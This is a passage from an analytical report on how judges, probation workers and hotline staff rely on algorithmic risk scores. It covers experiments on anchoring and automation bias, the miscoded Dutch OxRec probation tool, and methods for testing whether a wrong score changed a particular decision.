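None of these court studies shows whether people notice that a score is wrong. The best field evidence comes from child welfare, where a software fault created something close to a natural experiment. Since 2016, a tool has shown hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a score from 1 to 20 when they decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, some of the tool's input data were wrong, so it often showed staff the wrong score.

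In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the two scores with the staff's decisions. Staff decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so staff weren't simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

They probably didn't need to know about the fault to do this. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so they had their own reasons to think a score was too high or too low. Dutch probation workers also knew a good deal about the people they assessed with the faulty OxRec, but their training encouraged them to adjust their judgement towards the score. They may have done the same as the first group, but this is far from certain.

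### Why people follow or ignore scores

Judges sometimes lack the means to follow a recommendation. When Garrett and Monahan surveyed Virginia's circuit judges, 85 of the 161 replied, and about three quarters of those rated the local alternatives to jail as inadequate or almost non-existent. One said that an initial mental-health interview took thirteen weeks to arrange. In a separate analysis, Garrett and Monahan found that judges imposed more alternative sentences where more treatment was available. A judge may accept that a defendant is low risk and still send him to jail because the county lacks an adequate alternative.

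Judges may also override a score without doubting its prediction, because they are pursuing a different aim. Being under 30 added 13 points to Virginia's original score for nonviolent offenders, whereas five or more earlier terms in jail or prison added nine. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were often lenient with people under 23 despite their high scores, in keeping with a long tradition of treating the young as less culpable.

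Some judges distrust the scores. A Virginia judge reported paying very little attention to the worksheets, telling Garrett and Monahan, "I also don't go to psychics." Others may never have learned what the tool was for, since the training for new judges covered it in two slides.

Workload can lead judges to follow a score or to override it. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decided from the written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had little else to go on. In Virginia, two thirds of the judges surveyed opposed having to give written reasons for refusing a low-risk person an alternative, and several complained that it would take time. Kentucky did require written reasons for cash bail in such cases from 2013, but some judges wrote only "flight risk" or "danger".

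Fear of blame can lead judges to follow a score even if it doesn't change their view of the risk. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who wouldn't have. A low score offers some protection, because the judge can cite it as a second opinion. The researchers call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender featured in 1980s political attack ads. It would help explain why sentences for rape fell after Virginia introduced a tool that could only recommend longer ones. A judge influenced this way could truthfully tell an interviewer that she learned nothing about the defendant from the score, so a reviewer should also ask what she expected to happen to her if she released the defendant and he reoffended.

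A score that looks unreliable can also threaten a judge's standing. Sino Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how concerns about legitimacy affect bail judges' use of scores. The judges Esthappan interviewed used scores selectively, for example to get through routine cases or share responsibility for a decision, and set them aside when the scores seemed to misstate the danger.

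For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed judges and other officials in Pennsylvania about a sentencing tool. Most of the judges ignored it, and some called it "useless" or "a waste of time". Pruss attributes this more to how the courts had organised its use than to distrust of algorithms. After years of opposition, the state's sentencing commission had weakened the tool until it did little more than suggest that a judge get more information. Counties had their own customs about pre-sentence reports, and the tool's results didn't always reach the judge.

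### What a rate tells the reviewer of one case

Suppose two judges each agree with a tool's recommendation in 90% of cases. Their court calculates the recommendation in every case but hides it from the judge in a random half, so a researcher can compare how often each judge agrees with recommendations she has seen and with those she hasn't.

| | Agreement when she sees it | Agreement when the court hides it | Share of matching decisions that depended on it |
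|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90% | 89% | About 1% |
| Judge B | 90% | 60% | About 33% |

Judge A looks at the same criminal records as the tool and usually reaches the same conclusion unaided. The recommendation changes about one decision in a hundred. Judge B would often decide differently without it. If $a_1$ is the agreement rate with the recommendation visible and $a_0$ the rate with it hidden, the last column is

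$$\frac{a_1-a_0}{a_1}$$

This assumes that seeing a recommendation never pushes a judge away from it. If it sometimes does, the true share is higher, though for Judge A it can't exceed about 12%. Real agreement rates, such as the 95% that Spanish police report for VioGén, don't include a comparison set of cases where the recommendation was hidden, so they can't show whether someone is like Judge A or Judge B.

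Even a good estimate of the effect is an average. Judge A's 1% includes many cases in which no score would have changed her mind, such as a first arrest for shoplifting. The chance that she relied on the score would be higher in a close case, so the reviewer should look for figures on close cases.

The mid-Atlantic study provides such a figure for cases like that of Lamonte Mims in San Francisco, where a scoring error almost certainly turned a recommendation against release into one for it. In the mid-Atlantic city, changing the recommendation from "release" to "detain" cut releases by about 16%. If San Francisco's judges had responded the same way, then with a correct form they would have kept roughly one in six such defendants in jail and still released the other five. This is only a starting point, because the two cities used different tools and the prosecutor in Mims's case had vouched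 for the assessment. San Francisco's own release rate for people with a recommendation against release can't replace the estimate, because nobody knows how many of those who stayed in jail would have stayed there even without the score.

### A person's own earlier decisions as a baseline

A court's average may not describe a particular judge well. Garrett and Monahan found that the share of low-risk people given alternatives ranged from 7% to 85% across Virginia judges. Some of this variation probably reflects the availability of local treatment places and the mix of cases. Some reflects how lenient judges are in general, since the rates for higher-risk people also varied, from 0% to 60%. A judge who gives nearly everyone an alternative will agree with most low-risk recommendations even without relying on them.

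It may therefore be better to compare the judge's decision with her own earlier ones. In the invented case of the man who stole a car, one possible judge always ordered monthly check-ins after a missed court hearing, whatever the score. A reviewer could find that habit in her earlier cases with a similar charge and a missed hearing, ideally from before the court adopted the tool. If she had ordered monthly check-ins in nearly all of them, the same order in this case would be weak evidence of reliance. If she had usually released such people without conditions, a switch to check-ins after the court adopted the tool would suggest that the score influenced her, unless the law or her caseload had also changed.

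*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this approach, although it did not study risk scores. It analysed 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In similar cases, a magistrate made the same decision about 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. A magistrate's own record is therefore a better guide to her decisions than her colleagues' records, though she might still depart from it in about a quarter of similar cases.

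The researchers could also describe most magistrates' decisions with short formulas based on facts such as age and previous warrants. The formulas' accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the magistrates refused a personal bond (release without paying cash) in 82.5% of the cases, and a formula that always predicted refusal would have been right that often. Each magistrate also made decisions that no good formula could predict. When the researchers checked a sample of these against the hearing records and arrest forms, they found data errors, charges in other counties or details raised at the hearing. A reviewer who finds that a decision breaks a judge's usual pattern should look for such explanations before attributing the change to the score.

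Cases in which the score is missing can be misleading examples of unaided decisions. In Virginia, 62% of cases without a risk worksheet involved a written plea agreement, compared with 39% of cases with one. In many of the cases without a worksheet, the prosecution and defence may have settled the sentence before the judge saw the file.

The number of comparable cases is usually small as well. If a judge released 18 of 20 similar people before the tool arrived, her underlying release rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Her habits may also shift after a bad experience. Angelova and colleagues found that the less accurate judges detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. A reviewer should therefore note any such case in the weeks before the decision, and exclude any decisions the judge made after learning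 of the death under review.

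## Experiments on how people use risk scores

Court records rarely show what a judge would have decided without the score. Researchers can measure a score's influence in experiments, either by asking people for their view before showing them a score or by showing different people different scores. These experiments are less realistic than court decisions, because most participants have been members of the public who read a few sentences about a stranger and guessed whether he reoffended.

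### How often advice changes an answer

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, recruited 103 Americans online, most of whom had served on a jury. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether the defendant would commit a crime within two years. Participants then saw a computer program's prediction, with a note that the program was right 68% of the time, and could change their answer.

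Participants changed their answers in 390 of 5,150 cases (7.6%), switching to the program's answer in 340 and away from it in 50. Agreement with the program rose from 71.7% to 77.3%.

In the final answers, 77.3% matched the advice. Comparing them with the participants' first answers shows that 340 of the 3,982 matching answers, about one in twelve, matched only after the participant saw the advice, while the rest already did. A reviewer would need a first answer to make the same distinction about a real decision, but officers and judges seldom record one. Having to commit to a first answer may also have made participants reluctant to change it.

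Participants expected more crime than the program predicted, so they initially disagreed with 1,149 of its predictions of no new crime and only 309 of its predictions of a new crime. Seeing the predictions cut these disagreements by 18% and 26% respectively. The researchers concluded that predictions of no new crime had more effect, but those predictions changed more answers mainly because participants had disagreed with them more often at first.

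Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, asked 531 online workers for both a percentage and a yes-or-no prediction about people sentenced in Pennsylvania. About half gave their own answers before seeing the tool's percentage. The researchers measured its influence as

$$\frac{\text{revised estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{tool's estimate}-\text{first estimate}}$$

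On average, participants moved 37% of the way from their initial estimate toward the score, so someone who started at 20% and saw a score of 40% would typically have moved to about 27%. Participants changed only 10.2% of their yes-or-no answers, which suggests that a score can noticeably shift someone's view of the risk without changing their decision.

The same participants estimated, on average, that they had changed their yes-or-no answers in 34% of cases, more than three times the true figure. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study made the opposite mistake by denying a real influence. An officer may therefore overstate or understate how often the score changed her mind.

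### Telling bias from reasonable trust

In a case file, *automation bias* (following an automated cue despite contrary evidence) and *anchoring* (staying too close to the first number seen) can look the same as reasonable trust in an accurate tool.

Suppose an officer puts a man's risk at 20% and the tool puts it at 40%. If neither tends to err in a particular direction and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the tool a weight of

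$$w=\frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_h^2+\sigma_m^2}$$

where $\sigma_h$ is the typical size of the officer's error and $\sigma_m$ that of the tool's. If her errors are typically twice as large, $w$ is 0.8 and she should move to 36%. Moving most of the way to the score would then be sensible.

In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, the tool used every fact that participants had, plus some others, and predicted better than they did. Participants who wanted to be accurate should have adopted its percentage almost unchanged, so an average influence of 37% suggests that they relied on it too little. A judge who has also heard from the victim has a better reason than they did to keep to her own estimate.

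To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to vary something besides the score.

| Explanation | What researchers can vary | What they would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable trust | How accurate the tool is, and whether participants know it | People follow the more accurate tool more |
| Automation bias | Whether more reliable evidence contradicts the tool | People follow the tool anyway |
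| Anchoring | Whether the number comes before their own estimate, or whether it means anything at all | An early or meaningless number pulls the estimate towards it |

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested automation bias in students using a simulated flight task. The students knew that their gauges were completely reliable and that the automated aid was not. When the aid wrongly prompted them to act, most did so, even though the gauges showed no need to act.

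Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts in public decisions. Participants received a prediction about a teacher, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. This is evidence against a special deference to algorithms, but participants could still have deferred too much to both.

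The researchers also tested for *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about a group. They found it in an experiment with 904 members of the public, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert, but not in an experiment with 1,345 civil servants. The civil servants were tested shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had no results from civil servants before the scandal for comparison.

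Results from criminal justice are mixed too. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) found that online participants who saw a risk score raised their predictions more for Black defendants than for white ones. Fogliato and colleagues looked for the same effect and did not find it.

Dutch police officers have also followed advice selectively. Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the ones that fitted their professional intuition, and adding explanations made no difference. If officers elsewhere behave this way, many of their decisions that match a score would have been the same without it.

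### Whether people notice a wrong score

In another American experiment, researchers altered real scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. One group of online participants saw each defendant's score lowered by three points, and another saw it raised by three, within limits of 0 and 10. Both groups rated the same 40 defendants, and their own ratings averaged 3.88 with the lowered scores and 5.96 with the raised ones.

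The researchers called this anchoring, but participants who trusted the tool would also have moved towards its number, since they were not told that it was wrong. For a review of a faulty score, this distinction matters less than the finding that people who saw different scores rated the same defendant differently.

An earlier experiment by the same team shows why a reviewer's choice of comparison also matters. Participants who saw the true COMPAS scores predicted no more accurately than those who saw none (51.0% against 54.2%, a difference that could be due to chance). From this comparison alone, the researchers might have concluded that the scores hardly mattered.

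People also seem to be poor judges of a tool's quality. Green and Chen's participants could not reliably assess the accuracy of the tool's predictions or of their own. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told some participants after every case whether the defendant had reoffended. The feedback did not change how readily they followed the advice, even when most of the early advice was wrong. But each version of that test had only 20 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

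The hotline staff in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* were better than the online participants at resisting wrong scores, probably mainly because they had their own information about the family. The online participants had only a summary of facts, most of which the tool had already used. The staff's training and experience may also have helped.

A reviewer should therefore ask what the officer knew that could have made the score look wrong.

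### Seeing the score before forming a view

The other half of Fogliato and colleagues' participants saw the tool's percentage together with the description of the person. Their estimates ended up farther from the tool's than those of people who answered first and then revised, whereas anchoring on the percentage should have brought them closer.

| When participants gave the estimate | Average distance from the tool's estimate |
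|---|---|
| Before seeing the tool's percentage | 18.8 percentage points |
| With the tool's percentage visible from the start | 16.1 percentage points |
| After answering alone, seeing the percentage and revising | 13.3 percentage points |

The yes-or-no answers matched the tool's equally often in both groups, and Fogliato and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of anchoring. However, the two procedures differed in more than the order. People who answered before seeing the tool's answer looked at each case twice, and offering them a chance to revise may have encouraged revision.

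*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-examines the data from Fogliato and colleagues by comparing participants with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. By that standard, people who recorded their own estimate before seeing the tool's relied on the tool more appropriately, so the two procedures differed more than Fogliato and colleagues had concluded. In a separate experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen found that people predicted better if they recorded their own estimate first, whereas Fogliato and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy.

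The evidence that numbers can anchor legal judgements in general is clearer. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) had German legal professionals roll dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. The dice were loaded to come up low for some participants and high for others. Those who rolled high gave sentences of about eight months on average, compared with about five months for those who rolled low. Reasonable trust can't explain the difference, because the dice carried no information about the shoplifter. Since risk scores do carry information, we can't assume that they influence people in the same way or by the same amount.

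The order in which people record their own view and see the score still matters to a reviewer, even though its effect is unsettled, because a view recorded before seeing the score is a baseline for that case. Recording a view first may also help with accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses Fogliato and colleagues' data, argues for combining independent human and machine judgements instead of giving people advice.

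### Experiments with professionals

Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi, which has 43 items on matters such as criminal history, family and attitudes. Researchers there tested a version of it with 541 members of the public and 68 people with relevant training, including data scientists, criminology students and professionals from the Catalan justice department. Each participant estimated the risk of violent reoffending in 11 cases, and most then saw the tool's estimate and could revise their own.

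Members of the public revised about 26% of their estimates, data scientists 13%, and people with criminology or prison expertise 37%. These figures aren't comparable with the 7.6% in the Florida experiment, because adjusting a point on a scale is easier than reversing a yes-or-no answer. But they don't support the idea that experienced people generally ignore scores. The trained participants' average AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.71 after they saw the tool's estimate.

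The researchers also held discussion groups with 13 of the participants. Some professionals said that when they fill in the real RisCanvi form, they "compensate" for a high value on one item with lower values on others, so that the final score fits their view of the person. As with VioGén, the score then agrees with the user's view partly because that view shaped the answers. A reviewer could check for this by comparing the answers on the form with the interview notes they were based on.

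Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan (2020) gave 340 judges with sentencing experience a written case in which the defendant was either relatively poor or relatively affluent. Some judges also received risk assessment information, which made them less likely to imprison the affluent defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one, although the information was the same. The judges may have taken poverty as a sign that the risk was real, or they may have treated the same risk as a reason for leniency toward the affluent defendant and caution toward the poor one. Either way, relying on a score can make one judge more likely to choose prison and another less likely.

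### Time pressure

The best-known experiments on risk scores don't test whether hurried people rely more on a score, though it seems obvious that they would. Fogliato and colleagues' participants spent a median of only 10 seconds on each assessment, but they had no deadline for each case and chose their own pace. A comparison of quick and slow workers would therefore mostly reflect how much care they took.

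Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey (2022) studied time pressure in a task unrelated to justice. Participants searched X-ray images of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds, with or without an automated aid. Having less time made their decisions worse when they had no aid or received its advice before looking, but not when the advice came after their own inspection.

Reading an X-ray for a few seconds is very different from holding forty bail hearings in a morning. If a reviewer establishes from the logs that a judge had about a minute for each report, the reviewer can say that the judge had little chance to check the score. But these experiments don't justify saying that she followed it *because* she was rushed. She might equally have relied on a habit of her own, such as always doubling the previous bail.

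### Responsibility and expected blame

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues came closest to testing expected blame, using small payments and fines. They tried five payment schemes with 20 participants each and compared the results with the unpaid group, who had changed 7.6% of their answers.

| What the scheme rewarded or punished | Effect on answers before the advice | Share of answers changed after the advice |
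|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, with equal fines for every mistake | Almost none | No clear change |
| As above, with a larger fine for wrongly predicting a crime | Fewer predictions of crime (by 6.8 points) | No clear change |
| As above, with a larger fine for missing a crime | More predictions of crime (by 10.9 points) | No clear change |
| Siding with the program, with a large bonus for departing from it correctly | No clear change | About 14% |
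| Siding with the program, with a large fine for departing from it wrongly | No clear change | About 15% |

Fear of a particular mistake changed people's judgments before they saw the advice, but not how readily they followed it. They followed it more only when they were rewarded for following it. That reward scheme resembles an office where staff don't get into trouble for following the score but face an inquiry if they override it and turn out to be wrong.

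This suggests that reviewers should ask which mistake the officer expected to be blamed for, releasing a dangerous man or holding a harmless one, and whether following the score would have protected her if things went wrong. But losing 50 pence is a weak substitute for being named in a newspaper after a killing, and groups of 20 are small.

Responsibility can also make people more careful. In a later version of their flight experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found less automation bias among students who were told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. By contrast, an agency that demands written reasons only for overrides makes people answer for departing from the score but not for following it.

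### Why the laboratory and the courtroom differ

The experiments and the field research both mostly report modest effects, but a laboratory participant and a judge can disregard a score for quite different reasons.

One reason is that judges decide what to do, while most participants only predict. Fogliato and colleagues illustrate this difference with Pennsylvania drug cases. Judges incarcerated 68% of people charged with drug felonies and 21% of those charged with drug misdemeanours, although the two groups had almost the same rearrest rates (47% and 45%). The judges were presumably responding to the seriousness of the offence rather than the risk of rearrest.

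A score may also change how much weight people give to risk. In 2021 Green and Chen published an experiment with 2,140 laypeople, some of whom decided whether to release defendants before trial. Participants who saw a risk assessment responded more strongly to increases in the risk they perceived. Experiments that ask only for predictions would not detect this change, so they may understate a score's effect on decisions.

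The short case summaries in these online experiments leave out most of what happens in a courtroom, including anything a prosecutor says. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In the San Francisco and Milwaukee cases, what the prosecutor said or asked for may have mattered more than the form.

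Small changes in design can also reverse a result. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated a well-known experiment in which laypeople had predicted reoffending as well as an algorithm. They got the same result under similar conditions, but the algorithm was more accurate on three other datasets. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the original result was due in large part to telling participants after each case whether they had been right. Bail judges get no such feedback on the people they detain, and only late and incomplete feedback on those they release.

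### What a reviewer should check

The experiments are better at telling a reviewer where to look than what she will find there.

| Decision condition | What to look for | Strength of the experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information the tool lacked | Interview notes, camera footage or a case history that contradicted the score | Fairly good, when combined with the child-welfare study |
| Rewards for following the score | Rules that demand reasons only for overrides, and what happened to staff whose overrides went wrong | Moderate, from small groups and small sums |
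| Order of score and judgement | A draft, message or note that predates the score | Mixed on the effect, but such a record is valuable in any case |
| The person being assessed | How the same staff treated similar people of another ethnicity or income | Mixed |
| Time available | Whether the person could have checked the score at all | Weak for risk scores |

Even a strong average effect would not show what happened in one case. Participants in the Florida experiment changed about four of their 50 answers on average. The average would be the same if everyone had changed about four, or if eight people had changed nearly all of theirs and the rest none. An officer under review could resemble those eight people or the others.

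Opposite reactions to risk scores can cancel out in an average. This might have happened in Skeem, Scurich and Monahan's results if they had not separated the poor defendant from the affluent one. The average also depends on how researchers set up the experiment. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses data from the Dane County trial to simulate how the measured effect could have changed if researchers had assigned the scores to cases differently.

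A reviewer can therefore use these results to justify looking for an early draft or asking about past discipline. If the officer wrote "hold overnight" in a draft and then released the man after seeing a low score, the draft is evidence about her own decision, unlike the finding that online participants changed 7.6% of their answers.

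## Testing whether a different score would have changed the decision

From 2018 until early 2026, Dutch probation workers wrote advice after seeing an OxRec score that the software had calculated wrongly. Anyone with a person's answers and the published formula can calculate the correct score. It is also possible to find out whether correct scores would have led to different advice across thousands of cases taken together, and to partly answer that question for a single case, although the Dutch government says nobody can find out.

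### What the software got wrong

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found three faults by reading the source code, the design documents and the version history. The OxRec has one formula for people who have been in detention and another for people who haven't, and the software had swapped them. This raised the estimate for people who had not been detained and lowered it for those who had. The software also treated anyone detained for less than six months as if they had never been detained. These two faults cancelled out for this group, so the software applied the right formula to them. Finally, the weight for drug misuse in the formula for general reoffending was 0.512 when it should have been 0.571.

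The wrong drug weight did little harm by itself, because in the standard form of such a model it lowers a drug user's estimate by at most about two percentage points. That changes the category only for someone already close to a cut-off. The larger errors, some of them above 15 points, must come mainly from the swap and from two factors that the Dutch version leaves out, severe mental illness (such as psychosis) and migration background. The software scores everyone as having no severe mental illness. For migration background, it gives everyone 30.75% of the weight, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners whose records were used to develop the formula.

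To measure the combined effect, the inspectors simulated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and scored each one twice, once as the Dutch software did and once as the tool's designers intended.

| Result of the simulation | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Right category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
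| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

These are shares of possible combinations, not of real people. Half of the combinations describe women, although most people on probation are men, and presumably half describe someone with a severe mental illness. Metro's *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan* reported that the risk had been misjudged in about a quarter of the advice, but the actual figure was 21%, and it came from a simulation rather than a count of cases.

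Even the direction of the error may differ in practice. Most of the simulated errors were underestimates, but the swap raised scores for people who had not been detained. Many of the people probation workers assess are suspects awaiting trial, and their scores may have been too high more often than too low.

A reviewer also has to decide what counts as the correct score. The inspectors' version includes migration background, which the probation organisations had left out because using it would have breached the constitutional ban on discrimination. To find out how the software faults affected scores, it makes more sense to compare the score workers saw with the score the same tool would have shown if programmed properly.

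### The claim that nobody can know

State Secretary Rutte first wrote to parliament that nobody can reconstruct a human judgement afterwards, and applied this to the decisions of prosecutors and courts as well as to probation advice.

His successor, Claudia van Bruggen, made a slightly narrower claim when a member of parliament asked whether she would investigate the consequences of the errors. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, Van Bruggen (2026) wrote that it was impossible to establish the effect on advice "within this programme", meaning the probation service's plan to improve its algorithms. She gave the same reason as Rutte, which would rule out any study, though the quoted phrase alone might only mean that the programme has other tasks.

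She answered another member's questions the same day, in an exchange published as Coenradie and Van Bruggen's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026). She said she knew of nobody whom a court had demonstrably punished too harshly because of an algorithm's estimate, and referred to Rutte's letter. The absence of known cases is hardly reassuring, because according to that letter nobody can establish such effects. Both state secretaries promised parliament an update in the autumn of 2026, which the ministry does not appear to have published by early October.

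The inspectors did not investigate how the errors affected advice either, but they found signs besides the training podcast's coin-toss remark that workers relied on the score. In interviews, workers said that the OxRec counted as much as their own assessment and could be decisive when they were in doubt. Researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam had earlier analysed which factors best explained workers' final judgements. For general reoffending, the OxRec score and the person's offending history had the most influence, though the researchers did not consider the score decisive. For violence, the score had the most influence. Such an analysis can't fully separate the influence of the score from that of the facts used to calculate it, but the results make it hard to believe that thousands of wrong categories never changed any advice.

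### Estimating the effect on thousands of cases

As a rough estimate, if workers use the OxRec 44,000 times a year, as Metro reported, and the software puts 21% of people in the wrong category for general reoffending, it makes 9,240 such errors a year. If 10% to 30% of those errors changed the advice, they would alter 924 to 2,772 pieces of advice a year.

All three percentages are assumptions. The 21% comes from the simulation, and the 10% and 30% are plausible guesses. Researchers could replace each with an estimate.

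The 21% figure is the easiest to check. If the probation organisations have kept the answers from past cases, they can run those answers through corrected software and count how many categories change. They should count scores that were too low separately from those that were too high, because otherwise advice that was too lenient and advice that was too strict could cancel out in the average.

Researchers could estimate how often a wrong category changed the advice by comparing people on either side of a cut-off, as Stevenson and Doleac did in Virginia. A jump in the strictness of the advice between 29% ("low") and 30% ("medium") would show the effect of the category. This comparison might understate the whole score's effect, because workers also saw the percentage.

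Another way to test this is to compare workers' advice before and after the software was repaired. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, the probation service corrected the swapped formulas in the autumn of 2025, some months before it paused the tool on 12 February 2026. People assessed just after the repair therefore got different scores from similar people assessed just before it. Suppose workers advised strict conditions for 60% of the people whose category the repair would lower, and for 48% of such people afterwards. Suppose also that, over the same period, the share fell from 40% to 38% among people whose category stayed the same. Advice was then becoming slightly more lenient anyway, so the estimated effect of the lower category is 12 minus 2, or 10 percentage points.

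If the repair came in mid-November, workers completed about 11,000 assessments between then and the pause, which is probably enough to detect an effect of that size. The researchers would need the exact version history, because if the service corrected the swap but not the six-month rule, people with short detentions would have started getting the wrong formula when everyone else started getting the right one. The researchers would also need to know when staff learned of the faults. The inspectors warned the organisations' boards in July 2025, and a worker who heard about it might have stopped trusting the score before the repair.

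The months since the pause are less useful. Workers now give advice without the OxRec, but the service introduced checks by colleagues at the same time, and the errors were in the news.

Researchers could also run an experiment with 300 old case files in which the error changed the category, giving each file to two workers who don't know the case. One worker, chosen at random, would see the original score, and the other would see the corrected one. The difference in how often the two groups give a particular kind of advice would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which is enough to tell a difference of 10 points from one of 30.

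None of these studies requires anyone to reconstruct what a worker was thinking. They can't show which of the 9,240 people got different advice because of the error, but the government's claim was about whether any effect could be established at all.

### Replaying a single case

A review after a killing has to examine a single decision. In an invented case from 2023, a probation worker advises on a prisoner's early release. The software shows a 26% risk of reoffending within two years, which counts as low, but the correct figure is 33%, which counts as medium. She advises release, a court agrees, and four months later the man kills a neighbour.

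A replay gives the same file to comparable workers and changes only the score. It could go as follows:

1. The reviewers assemble the file as it stood on the day of the advice, including the layout of the screen. They leave out everything that happened later.
2. They make two versions, one with "26%, low" and one with "33%, medium". If another document mentions the score, they change it there too. (In the San Francisco case, they would have to decide what the prosecutor would have said about a form that recommended against release.)
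3. They recruit 40 workers with similar training and experience, preferably from other regions, who don't recognise the case.
4. They assign each worker to one version at random. Nobody sees both, since that would reveal what the study is about.
5. They put the file among several ordinary ones. A worker who receives a single file from a review team will guess that the case ended badly.
6. They give the workers roughly the time and caseload that the original worker had, and ask for the advice before asking for reasons.

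Before they see the answers, the reviewers should also write down what will count as the same advice. Otherwise, they can make the score look more or less important by choosing whether "release with a tag" counts as release.

Keeping the outcome from participants protects against hindsight bias, but their knowledge of the tool is harder to deal with. Since February 2026, every Dutch probation worker has had reason to distrust the OxRec, so a replay held now would probably understate how much workers relied on it in 2023. The 2025 software repair could provide a check, because it happened before the errors became public.

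Suppose that 15 of the 20 workers who see the low score advise release, compared with 7 of the 20 who see the corrected one. The shares are 75% and 35%, a difference of 40 percentage points. With so few people, chance could account for part of it. The usual 95% confidence interval is

$$0.40 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times 0.25}{20}+\frac{0.35\times 0.65}{20}}$$

or about 12 to 68 points. A method better suited to small samples gives about 9 to 62. The score therefore very probably affects what workers advise on this file, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

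### The probability that the score was necessary

The 40-point difference is an average over all the workers who might have had the case. The reviewers instead want to know how likely it is that the original worker, who saw the low score and advised release, would not have advised release if she had seen the correct score.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, calls this the *probability of necessity*. In his notation, $X=x$ means that she saw the low score and $Y=1$ that she advised release. $Y_{x'}$ is the advice she would have given with the corrected score $x'$. Then

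$$PN = P(Y_{x'}=0 \mid X=x,\ Y=1)$$

A replay can't measure this probability directly, because each participant sees only one version of the file. We know that 75% advise release with the low score and 35% with the corrected one, but not how many workers would change their advice if they saw the other version. Jin Tian and Pearl showed in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000) how far such data can narrow it down. If $p_1$ is the share advising release with the original score and $p_0$ the share with the corrected one, then

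$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{1-p_0}{p_1}$$

where a result below 0 counts as 0 and one above 1 counts as 1. Here the lower bound is 0.40/0.75, or about 53%, and the upper bound is 0.65/0.75, or about 87%.

Sorting 100 hypothetical workers by what they would do with each score shows where the bounds come from. Both columns below fit the replay results exactly.

| How the worker would respond | Fewest who depend on the score | Most who depend on the score |
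|---|---|---|
| Advises release with either score | 35 | 10 |
| Advises release only with the low score | 40 | 65 |
| Advises release only with the medium score | 0 | 25 |
| Never advises release | 25 | 0 |
| **Total advising release with the low score** | **75** | **75** |

The original worker is one of the 75 who advise release after seeing the low score. Of those 75, 40 (53%) would have changed their advice in the middle column and 65 (87%) in the last column.

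The higher figure is correct only if 25 workers in 100 would advise release when the risk rating is higher but not when it is lower. A few might, for instance if a medium rating gives access to a treatment programme that makes release look safe, but a quarter seems far too many. If nobody reacts that way, the probability is 53%, and if five in 100 do, it is 60%. The true figure is therefore probably near the bottom of the range.

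These calculations treat 75% and 35% as exact, but with 20 workers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the lower bound runs from about 11% to 76%. With 100 in each group and the same shares, it would still run from about 38% to 65%. To be confident that the lower bound is above 50%, the reviewers would need nearly 1,800 workers in each group, which is not feasible for one case. A replay of realistic size can show that a score probably affected a decision, but often cannot show by itself that the decision more likely than not depended on the score.

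The test can also show that a score probably made no difference. If 15 of 20 workers had advised release with the low score and 14 of 20 with the corrected one, the probability that the corrected score would have changed the decision would be between 7% and 40%, before accounting for sampling error. The reviewers would then do better to look for the cause elsewhere in the file.

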